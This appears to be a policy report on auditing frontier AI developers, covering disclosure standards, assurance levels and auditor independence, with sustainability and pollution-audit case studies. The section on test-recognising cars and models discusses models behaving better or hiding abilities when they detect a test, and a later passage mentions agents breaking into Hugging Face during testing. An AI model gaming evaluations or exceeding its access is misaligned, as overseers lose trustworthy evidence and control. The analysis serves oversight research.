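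Safeguard test results are comparable only if the same tester treats every model alike, so a regulator could let one or more outside groups run the tests and publish the cost, the date and the exact model version. It should wait to compare incident counts, security levels or raw capability scores between developers until each has an agreed method. It doesn't need to produce an overall grade, because people can choose their own weights if it publishes the separate results.

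Better figures could also interest people with money at stake. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors and investors need standardised AI disclosures before they can reward careful companies. They value an investment by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its expected return:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. With an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $4 million and a λ of 1, the investment is worth $6 million. If comparable safety figures persuaded the investor that σ was only $2 million, the investment would be worth $8 million, so the developer has a reason to publish such figures. But, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, the expected return covers only the investor's own gains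 and losses unless someone adds the harm to others. Investors may therefore ask for figures on reliability and lawsuits before figures on pandemic risk.

### Fixed measures can go out of date

AI changes faster than standards bodies update their standards. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and its sister body for electrical standards may take as long as 12. Next year, every model may pass a virology test that separates good models from bad ones today. If a law named that test, developers would have to keep reporting results that no longer distinguished one model from another.

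This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against standardising how developers report test results. The number of questions, the model version and the human comparison will be worth knowing whichever test replaces the current one. A regulator can also give each test a version number and update it through a simpler process than passing a law.

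When a measure is updated, new results can't be compared with those from earlier years unless the old and new versions are both used for a time. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they often price both baskets for a while to connect the two series. If Wan and colleagues had also scored companies on the old indicators in 2025, readers could have seen how much of the 17-point fall came from the new indicators. That would have added a lot of work to an index that already took a year to produce, but a regulator could ask developers to run an old and a new test on the same model, which would take far less work.

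### Measured work can crowd out the rest

Staff tend to focus on improving a number when they know outsiders will judge it. The Chinese companies that had to report on their efforts to fight poverty spent more on those efforts, but they also polluted more. At an AI developer, a safety team might spend a month making well-known attacks on its safeguards harder to carry out and put off looking for dangers that nobody has defined yet.

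In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when some tasks in a job are easy to measure and others aren't, strong rewards for the first kind can pull effort away from the second, so a weaker reward may produce better work overall. A regulator should therefore be careful about attaching large penalties or public contracts to one score. The regulator can use a bad result as a reason to ask questions, and fine developers for hiding or falsifying results.

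A regulator can also ask for a written account of what the figures leave out, such as risks the developer considers serious but can't yet measure. These accounts will be hard to compare, and some will be boilerplate. But having no measures doesn't protect unmeasured work either, because developers' staff already have sales figures and capability scores to attend to.

### Cars and models that recognise a test

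Volkswagen's test-detecting software came to light after researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. According to Dhanorkar, the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning of what AI developers might do with selective or flawed evidence.

With AI, the model itself may recognise a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if a model did behave better or hide its abilities when it detected signs of a test,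 its developer could report the results honestly and in full and still mislead readers.

STREAM's checklist has no separate item on whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A regulator could add one, requiring developers to say whether they looked for signs of this, what they found, and whether the model's behaviour changed when they made the test more realistic. Finding no signs would be only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

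After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added a road test to its laboratory emissions test. AI developers could similarly compare samples of real use, with personal details removed, with how the model behaved in tests. This would work for common behaviour, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, but it would work badly for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can't wait for someone to attempt a biological attack to find out whether its test results were right.

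## Deciding what an independent check should cover

A regulator can make developers report their tests and incidents in a standard form, but somebody still has to check what they report. A law that only requires an "independent audit" leaves most of the important decisions open. An auditor could tell the public it had audited a developer after confirming that the developer copied its test scores correctly from its records, or after spending a year inside the company and judging whether its next model is safe to release.

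### How an assurance engagement works

Sustainability reporting has a settled procedure for outside checks, borrowed from financial auditing. Suppose the delivery company from the earlier example, which reported Scope 1 emissions of 270 tonnes, hires a practitioner to check that figure:

1. The company and the practitioner agree on the subject matter, in this case a year's emissions from the company's own vans.
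2. They identify the criteria, meaning the rules for measuring it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol determines, for example, whether leased vans count.
3. The practitioner works out where the figure is most likely to be wrong and gathers evidence, such as fuel invoices and a list of vans.
4. The practitioner compares the evidence with the figure. If the invoices show 120,000 litres of diesel instead of 100,000, the right answer is 324 tonnes, and the practitioner asks the company to correct it.
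5. The practitioner issues a conclusion, worded to match the agreed level of assurance.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote the main international standard for this work, ISSA 5000. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that under the standard, a practitioner can check a company's report only if the company used suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner must also expect to be able to get the evidence needed.

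### Limited and reasonable assurance

The company can ask for limited assurance, which is based mostly on interviews and comparisons, or reasonable assurance, for which the practitioner also traces figures to records. The table draws on the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025).

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the practitioner looks for likely errors | In each disclosure as a whole | In each claim within a disclosure, such as that the total is complete and covers the right year |
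| Conclusion | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report is wrong | "In our opinion", the report is right "in all material respects" |

A practitioner who does less work is less likely to notice a problem, so a clean conclusion with limited assurance is much weaker evidence than one with reasonable assurance. The template assurance reports state this and warn that practitioners are more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes.

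A practitioner who isn't satisfied can instead issue a qualified conclusion, which accepts the report except for a stated problem; an adverse conclusion, which rejects it; or a disclaimer, which means the practitioner couldn't get enough evidence to conclude anything. If an AI audit allowed only "pass" or "fail", the auditor couldn't honestly give either verdict to a developer that withheld its test logs.

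The IAASB issued ISSA 5000 in November 2024, but it applies only to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so the first calendar-year reports it covers will be those for 2027. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists 16 jurisdictions that had adopted it or an equivalent by February 2026, including Britain, Brazil and Canada. Australia started early, with reporting periods from January 2025. France, Spain and several other EU countries were waiting for the European Commission to adopt a limited assurance standard based on ISSA 5000. Most jurisdictions that are making assurance compulsory have started with limited assurance.

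### Are assured reports more accurate?

Researchers seldom know a company's true emissions or injury figures, so they have had to judge the accuracy of its reports from indirect signs. *Sustainability reporting assurance* (Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020) reviews several studies that found assured reports more reliable or more credible. In one, 29 Swedish companies described internal improvements that followed from assurance, including better reporting procedures. However, careful companies may be more likely to pay for assurance, and some of the studies measured readers' confidence, which can rise without the report improving.

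Corrections are more direct evidence. Brian Ballou and colleagues found in 2018 that companies with assured reports were more likely to restate earlier figures, which suggests that outside checkers catch mistakes. Published restatements may understate this benefit, because companies make many corrections before they publish. In 2011, the practitioner for African Rainbow Minerals, a South African mining company, reported finding inaccurate figures from some sites, all of which the company had dealt with by the end of the check.

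Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria examined the assurance statements in 337 mining and energy reports from 2006 to 2015 that declared the Global Reporting Initiative's A+ level. About 69% of the statements gave only limited or moderate assurance. Only 40% of those in mining and 21% of those in energy specified which pages or indicators the assurance provider had checked. More than 90% mentioned interviews inside the company, but only 7% mentioned interviews with outsiders, who might have been more willing to bring up events the company had left out. About 19% disclaimed responsibility for matters such as the reliability of the data.

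Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria conclude that assurance is largely disconnected from real sustainability problems. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that readers usually couldn't tell what the assurance practitioners had checked. The researchers read the published statements, not the working papers, so some practitioners may have done thorough work and described it badly. All the statements predate the ISSA 5000 assurance standard.

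Assurance providers have doubts about their work too. Boiral and three colleagues interviewed 38 of them for *Ethical Issues in the Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2019). The main ethical problems that emerged were commercial pressure, familiarity with clients, overlap between auditing and consulting, and largely symbolic checks. These admissions are somewhat more credible because the providers earn their living from assurance.

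### Accurate reports that leave out the worst

Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, received a clean limited conclusion on its 2012 sustainability report. Norway's Climate and Pollution Agency had criticised failings in the company's preparations for North Sea oil spills, but according to Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, the report didn't explicitly cover them. The news article they cite dates from June 2011, so the failings may have belonged in the previous year's report. The example still fits Boiral's earlier finding that even highly graded reports left out most of the bad news.

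ISSA 5000 should in principle prevent this because it treats a material omission as a misstatement, but a company can still get a clean conclusion on an incomplete report in at least three ways.

An independent check can cover only part of a report. One of the IAASB's model assurance reports covers only the sections on governance and risk management and the Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The practitioner has to read the rest for inconsistencies, but gives no conclusion on it. The practitioner for MOL Group, a Hungarian oil company, wrote in 2010 that they had "not sought evidence to support the statements and claims" in the report.

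An independent check can also use narrow criteria. What accountants call compliance criteria require a company to disclose only the items on a list, while fair presentation criteria also require whatever else readers need for a fair picture. California's ten topics are more like compliance criteria, so a framework could cover all of them and still leave out a danger the legislature hadn't thought of.

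Finally, the auditor may get nearly all its evidence from the company. Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria point out that practitioners could easily have compared reports with news coverage and environmental agencies' records, but found no sign that they had. A rule for AI audits could require the auditor to search court filings, incident databases and customers' complaints before reading the company's account.

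### Four questions an AI audit might answer

An audit of an AI developer could answer any of four questions, each of which requires a different comparison:

| Question | What the auditor compares | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the published statement true? | The statement and the company's records | The developer reported a score of 38% on a dangerous-capability test, but its logs show 52% |
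| Did the company follow its framework? | Its conduct and its promises | It promised outside testers 20 days and gave them 12 |
| Is the framework adequate? | Its promises and the danger | Skilled attackers usually need 40 days to find a way past such safeguards |
| Is the model's risk acceptable? | The remaining risk and the most that society will tolerate | The chance of a mass-casualty attack is still too high |

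A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A developer can truthfully report that it skipped a test, or follow a bad framework exactly. It can follow a good framework and still produce a model with a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. A weak model may be harmless even if its developer's framework is useless.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) separates reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. Whether a risk is acceptable needs its own category because it isn't purely a technical question. An auditor may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

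### Two clauses under audit

Suppose one developer's framework contains this clause:

> We may consider pausing development where appropriate.

A competitor's contains a clause with a named test, a threshold and a deadline:

> If a model scores above 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test, we will suspend its release within two days. We will not resume it until an outside team has spent 20 working days trying to bypass the model's biological safeguards and failed.

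The test is the one on which OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

| Question | "May consider pausing" | Named test, threshold and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the published statement true? | "We followed our policy on pausing" is true whatever happened | The auditor can check the published score against the test logs |
| Did the company follow its framework? | Yes, always | No, if the score was 43% and the release went ahead on schedule |
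| Is the framework adequate? | No, because it commits the company to nothing | Debatable: 40% may be too high, or the test may miss other biological dangers |
| Is the model's risk acceptable? | The clause doesn't help | The outside team's results help, but a better team might have succeeded |

An auditor can never find a breach of the vague clause, but the developer with the precise clause could breach it by missing a deadline by one day. A reader comparing the two audit reports might then conclude that the developer with the empty promise was safer.

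Auditors therefore need a separate verdict for promises they can't test. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out commitments that need a clearer definition. They also suggest replacing optional clauses with conditional promises. For instance, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to seek outside experts' views before a final decision, but could instead have specified when the company must seek them.

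Another approach is to turn each promise into a list of controls, which are specific procedures that the auditor can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. Their controls include appointing two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. Controls make a vague aim much easier to audit, but a company could have every control in place and still have a safety case that is wrong. The company could also weaken its promises by writing easy controls, and unless it published the controls, this would be harder to spot than a change to the framework.

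### What current and proposed schemes would check

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Which question it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from January 1, 2028 | Unclear: whether the developer follows its framework, whether its safeguards are adequate, or both |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by the companies that signed it | Outside tests provide evidence on the model's risk |
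| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Whether safety protocols are adequate |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Proposal | Mainly truth and compliance, with some judgement of adequacy |
| Third-party compliance reviews | Proposal; Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission them by May 2025 | Whether the developer follows its framework |
| Reviews of companies' risk reports | Voluntary, with a few examples | How large one particular risk is |

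According to Mondaq, auditors in Illinois will examine model risks and mitigations "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has an equivalent for AI safeguards. One auditor could satisfy this wording by checking that the safeguards exist, while another could try to break them. Illinois has about a year to decide which kind of audit it wants.

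Signatories to the European code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also regularly assess whether they followed their framework and whether it is adequate. Separating these two questions is useful, but the companies do both assessments themselves and send them to the AI Office, so neither is an independent check.

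The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would go furthest. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the bill would require an independent organisation to determine whether a company's protocols were rigorous enough to deal with catastrophic risk. OpenAI supports this requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

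Reviews of risk reports have so far been small and voluntary. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Outside experts also reviewed the safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for outside experts, in some circumstances, to read its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their views. Such a review can test a company's reasoning in depth, but METR's agreement about sabotage was not evidence about the risks from biological weapons or stolen model weights.

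### How confident should the auditor be?

Once the question is chosen, someone still has to decide how thoroughly the auditor must investigate it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers should place in a conclusion. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, led the work.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
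|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, with some internal documents and interviews | Undisclosed systems; staff who don't follow the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; skilled fraud |
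| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. On their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, even AAL-2 would cost only about 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the states' heavier duties begin. Several of the paper's many co-authors worked for organisations that could carry out such audits, including three at METR, whose review of Anthropic's report the paper counts among the first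 AAL-1 audits.

The paper's most useful warning is that an audit can describe one part of a company accurately and still give a false picture of the whole. An auditor may test the flagship model while the company uses a riskier version internally. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit ends. It may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor who checked only the released products could have written an accurate report that was irrelevant to the attack.

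A yearly audit has a related weakness, because the developer may replace the audited model long before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. They also propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and fast-changing settings continuously.

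### Letting the auditor see secrets

An auditor can read details that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. This is one of the main advantages of an audit over public disclosure, but it means that secrets could also leak from the auditor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count isn't limited to auditors, but it shows that the worry is reasonable.

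Companies in other industries already manage this risk. They let outsiders read sensitive papers in a supervised room, issue them monitored laptops, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Auditors can also answer many compliance questions without seeing the most dangerous material. To check whether outside testers got their 20 days, an auditor needs contracts, access logs and a few interviews, not details of how the testers attacked the model.

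The auditor could also check the redactions that California allows. Readers can't tell whether a developer has used them to hide something embarrassing, but an auditor who had read the full version could.

If readers can't see the evidence, they need to know what the auditor examined. Illinois requires a developer to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving it, and to give officials the full report if they ask. A summary could turn out as uninformative as the sustainability statements that didn't specify which pages the practitioner had checked. A better one might read:

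> We tested two versions of the company's main model between 1 March and 30 April. We did not test models that it uses only in-house. We interviewed 14 employees, whom we chose from a full staff list. The company refused to show us its records of security incidents. We could not test 9 of the framework's 31 promises, because no conduct would break them. Our findings no longer apply if the company changes the model's safeguards.

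None of this would help an attacker much, but a customer would learn that the audit didn't cover in-house models, and an official would have a reason to ask for the missing records. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the public summary, which would make it harder for the company to leave out the refusal.

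### Can anyone audit adequacy yet?

Critics can object that nobody should certify a safety framework as adequate before experts agree on what adequate means. ISSA 5000 requires suitable criteria, and none exist for most AI dangers. Without them, two competent auditors could disagree about the same framework as widely as ESG rating agencies do. A certificate might also do more harm than no certificate. Brundage and colleagues note that people tend to think a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less.

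This is a good argument against certificates, but it doesn't rule out every judgement of adequacy. Even without a complete standard, an auditor can often show that a framework is inadequate. If a framework relies on a safeguard that testers bypass in an afternoon, it has a serious gap whatever criteria the experts eventually choose. Security testers already work this way, by looking for a way in and reporting what they find. Showing that a framework is adequate is much harder, because the auditor would have to rule out every important way it could fail.

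Auditors can also give a reasoned opinion that others can dispute, as METR did. In the meantime, they could compare each framework with competitors' strongest commitments and ask the company to explain any gap. This would identify companies that lag behind their competitors, but it would miss a weakness shared by the whole industry.

The history of sustainability assurance partly supports both sides. Practitioners checked reports under more general standards for about two decades before ISSA 5000, so useful work can begin before a dedicated standard exists. But the 337 uninformative statements also come from that period, and companies used them to reassure the public.

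A legislature could reasonably start by requiring audits that check whether developers' statements are true and whether developers follow their frameworks. Auditors would also have to report any serious inadequacy they found and list the promises they couldn't test, but they wouldn't certify that the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require more. If Congress wants auditors to determine whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, Congress or a regulator will first have to decide what that level is.

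## Choosing and paying the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, then decides whether to rehire it. Suppose an auditor discovers that an AI developer broke its safety framework. If the auditor reports the breach, there is a 50% chance that the developer, a client worth $5 million, will leave, so the expected cost of reporting honestly is $2.5 million. If the auditor issues a false clean report, there is a 5% chance that officials will find out and fine it $2 million, an expected cost of $0.1 million. On these invented figures, lying leaves the auditor $2.4 million better off.

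A regulator could remove the first cost by assigning auditors at random, because the developer could no longer drop one for an adverse report. It could raise the second cost by re-inspecting a random fifth of audits. If re-inspection always exposes a false report, the chance of getting caught rises from 5% to 24% (the original 5%, plus a fifth of the remaining 95%), and the expected penalty rises to $0.48 million.

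| Rule | Expected cost of an honest adverse report | Expected cost of a false clean report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | $2.5 million | $0.1 million | Lie |
| Developer chooses, with re-inspection | $2.5 million | $0.48 million | Lie |
| Random assignment | $0 | $0.1 million | Tell the truth, narrowly |
| Random assignment, with re-inspection | $0 | $0.48 million | Tell the truth |

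With re-inspection alone, the penalty would have to exceed about $10.4 million for honesty to pay. Random assignment alone reduces the cost of honesty, but so little that the auditor might still save more by skipping the tests, or might accept a bribe.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of both changes and two others in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator.

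The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the readings.

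The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
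3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, so that they could combine different pollutants. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two:

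Δ = (Δ<sub>water</sub> + Δ<sub>air</sub>) / 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the college's on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without the auditors' knowledge. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had also placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Many auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

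The new rules cut this kind of false report by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to be impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

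About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

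The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It ordered a plant's power cut off, or threatened closure, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Honest audits gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was willing to act on them. Audits would give an AI developer no such reason to fix problems if officials did not act on the reports.

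### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of the four changes but not the effect of each one, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. Central payment, for instance, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

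Accuracy pay may have had an effect. It began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned accuracy pay, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. The evidence on repeat checks is more tentative. Late in the study, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants outside the scheme, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those too.

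This experiment doesn't show whether the cheapest part of the Gujarat scheme would work on its own, or what happens after two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but these figures rest mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does.

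### The Karachi factory fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory on August 20 under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had visited the factory and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety.

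Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* attributes the high death toll to inadequate fire exits, blocked staircases and barred windows. RINA (2018) replied that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, but no longer did when the fire broke out. Somebody could have blocked the staircases in that time, but it is harder to believe that the shortage of exits arose after the audit. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

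In 2018 eight organisations filed a complaint against the auditor RINA with the Italian office that handles complaints under OECD guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect and act on safety and labour abuses (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018).

Factories normally hire and pay their own SA8000 certifiers, so RINA had the usual conflict of interest. But none of these accounts shows that RINA softened its findings to keep a client. Inspectors who were rushed or poorly trained, or who gave notice of their visit, might have missed the same dangers.

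Audits for the factory's customer did no better. The German retailer KiK wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent party had audited the factory for it four times, until no fire-safety findings remained. The last audit was in December 2011. Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory may achieve little if whoever chooses instead also benefits from a clean report, as KiK did because it had orders to place.

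### The Brumadinho dam

The records of the Brumadinho disaster show the pressure on the auditor more clearly. On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near the Brazilian town, killing 270 people. Brazilian rules required the mine's owner, Vale, to submit regular declarations that the dam was stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that Vale had hired, signed one in September 2018.

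In 2022 the SEC sued Vale, alleging that the company had obtained the certificate fraudulently. One dispute was over the dam's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is only just strong enough. The dam had failed by liquefaction, in which the waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Before the collapse, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a factor of 1.09 for this kind of failure, while the SEC cited 1.3 as the accepted minimum.

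Brazilian prosecutors brought criminal charges in 2020, relying partly on the engineers' emails. In one, an engineer predicted that Vale would corner them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign even if the dam didn't pass. Prosecutors also alleged that Vale had dropped another firm that was unwilling to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. In 2023, Vale paid $55.9 million to settle a case in which the SEC also accused it of giving investors false assurances about its dams in its sustainability reports.

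If the prosecutors are right, Vale's auditor was in much the same position as the one in the opening example. It had seen a competitor lose the work for giving an unwelcome answer, and it had other contracts with Vale to protect.

### Who chooses the AI auditor?

The main American arrangements for AI auditors all date from September 2026, and all of them let the developer choose.

On September 29, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord that includes a promise to use external auditors. According to National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for these auditors and gives the government no role in selecting or approving them.

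California's governor signed two laws on the subject on September 9. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one of these auditors, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. But if somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the Act will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to pay for an audit and another reason to want a favorable result.

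The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may then sell or conduct audits of AI controls that are necessary for compliance with state law. California doesn't require an audit of safety frameworks, so the registry may have little effect on them at first.

Also in September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this for the whole industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

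| | White House accord | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses | Developer may choose an organisation that the state has designated | Developer chooses from the registry | Developer invites them |
| Payment | No rule | Developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | Developer may pay "reasonable compensation" | For developer and evaluator to agree |
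| Access | No rule | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report material gaps | Inside the company, on terms the developer accepts |
| Publication | None required | Yearly reports on the organisation's methods and funding, not on each audit's findings | Auditor gives the report to the developer | For developer and evaluator to agree |
| Removal | No rule | State can suspend or end the designation | State can remove an auditor from the registry after notice and a chance to respond | For developer and evaluator to agree |

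California's system resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, where the state also certified auditors and could strike them off while the plants chose and paid them. SB 813's ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a developer can pay the full fee for an adverse report and hire a different auditor the next year.

AB 1405 requires auditors to describe anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their access. These are among the most useful facts an audit report could contain, but the auditor doesn't have to give them to anyone except the developer, which can keep them private.

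Embedding evaluators in the company could improve access the most, since someone who works there for months can ask about a decision while people are still making it. American bank supervisors already keep examiners in the largest banks, but those examiners work for the supervisor, and senior ones generally have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. If a developer can choose and dismiss its embedded evaluators, they will see more than a visiting auditor but may be no freer to report it.

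### What is harder in AI

An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so it could usually tolerate losing one client. An AI auditor with four large developers as clients could lose a quarter of its income if one left. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

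Having few clients also makes biased audits harder to spot. The Gujarat researchers had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just below the legal limit. Half a dozen AI audits a year won't reveal much of a pattern.

There are also few qualified auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an early draft of AB 1405 noted a warning from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one of them helped design its safeguards while another employs its former safety chief, only one is left for a random draw. The regulator may have to appoint the least conflicted auditor and publish its reasons.

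Developers and evaluators also recruit from the same small group of specialists. Under AB 1405, people who are auditing a developer may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the developer in the subject being audited. Earlier drafts of the bill would have banned auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final text doesn't. An evaluator can therefore give a developer a favourable audit and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. A longer ban could discourage talented people from becoming auditors, though a regulator could reduce that effect by paying them during the waiting period.

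Even an auditor the developer didn't choose will depend on the developer for access to the model. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A developer could similarly prepare a particular version of its model for testing, or give a friendly evaluator earlier access to its next model.

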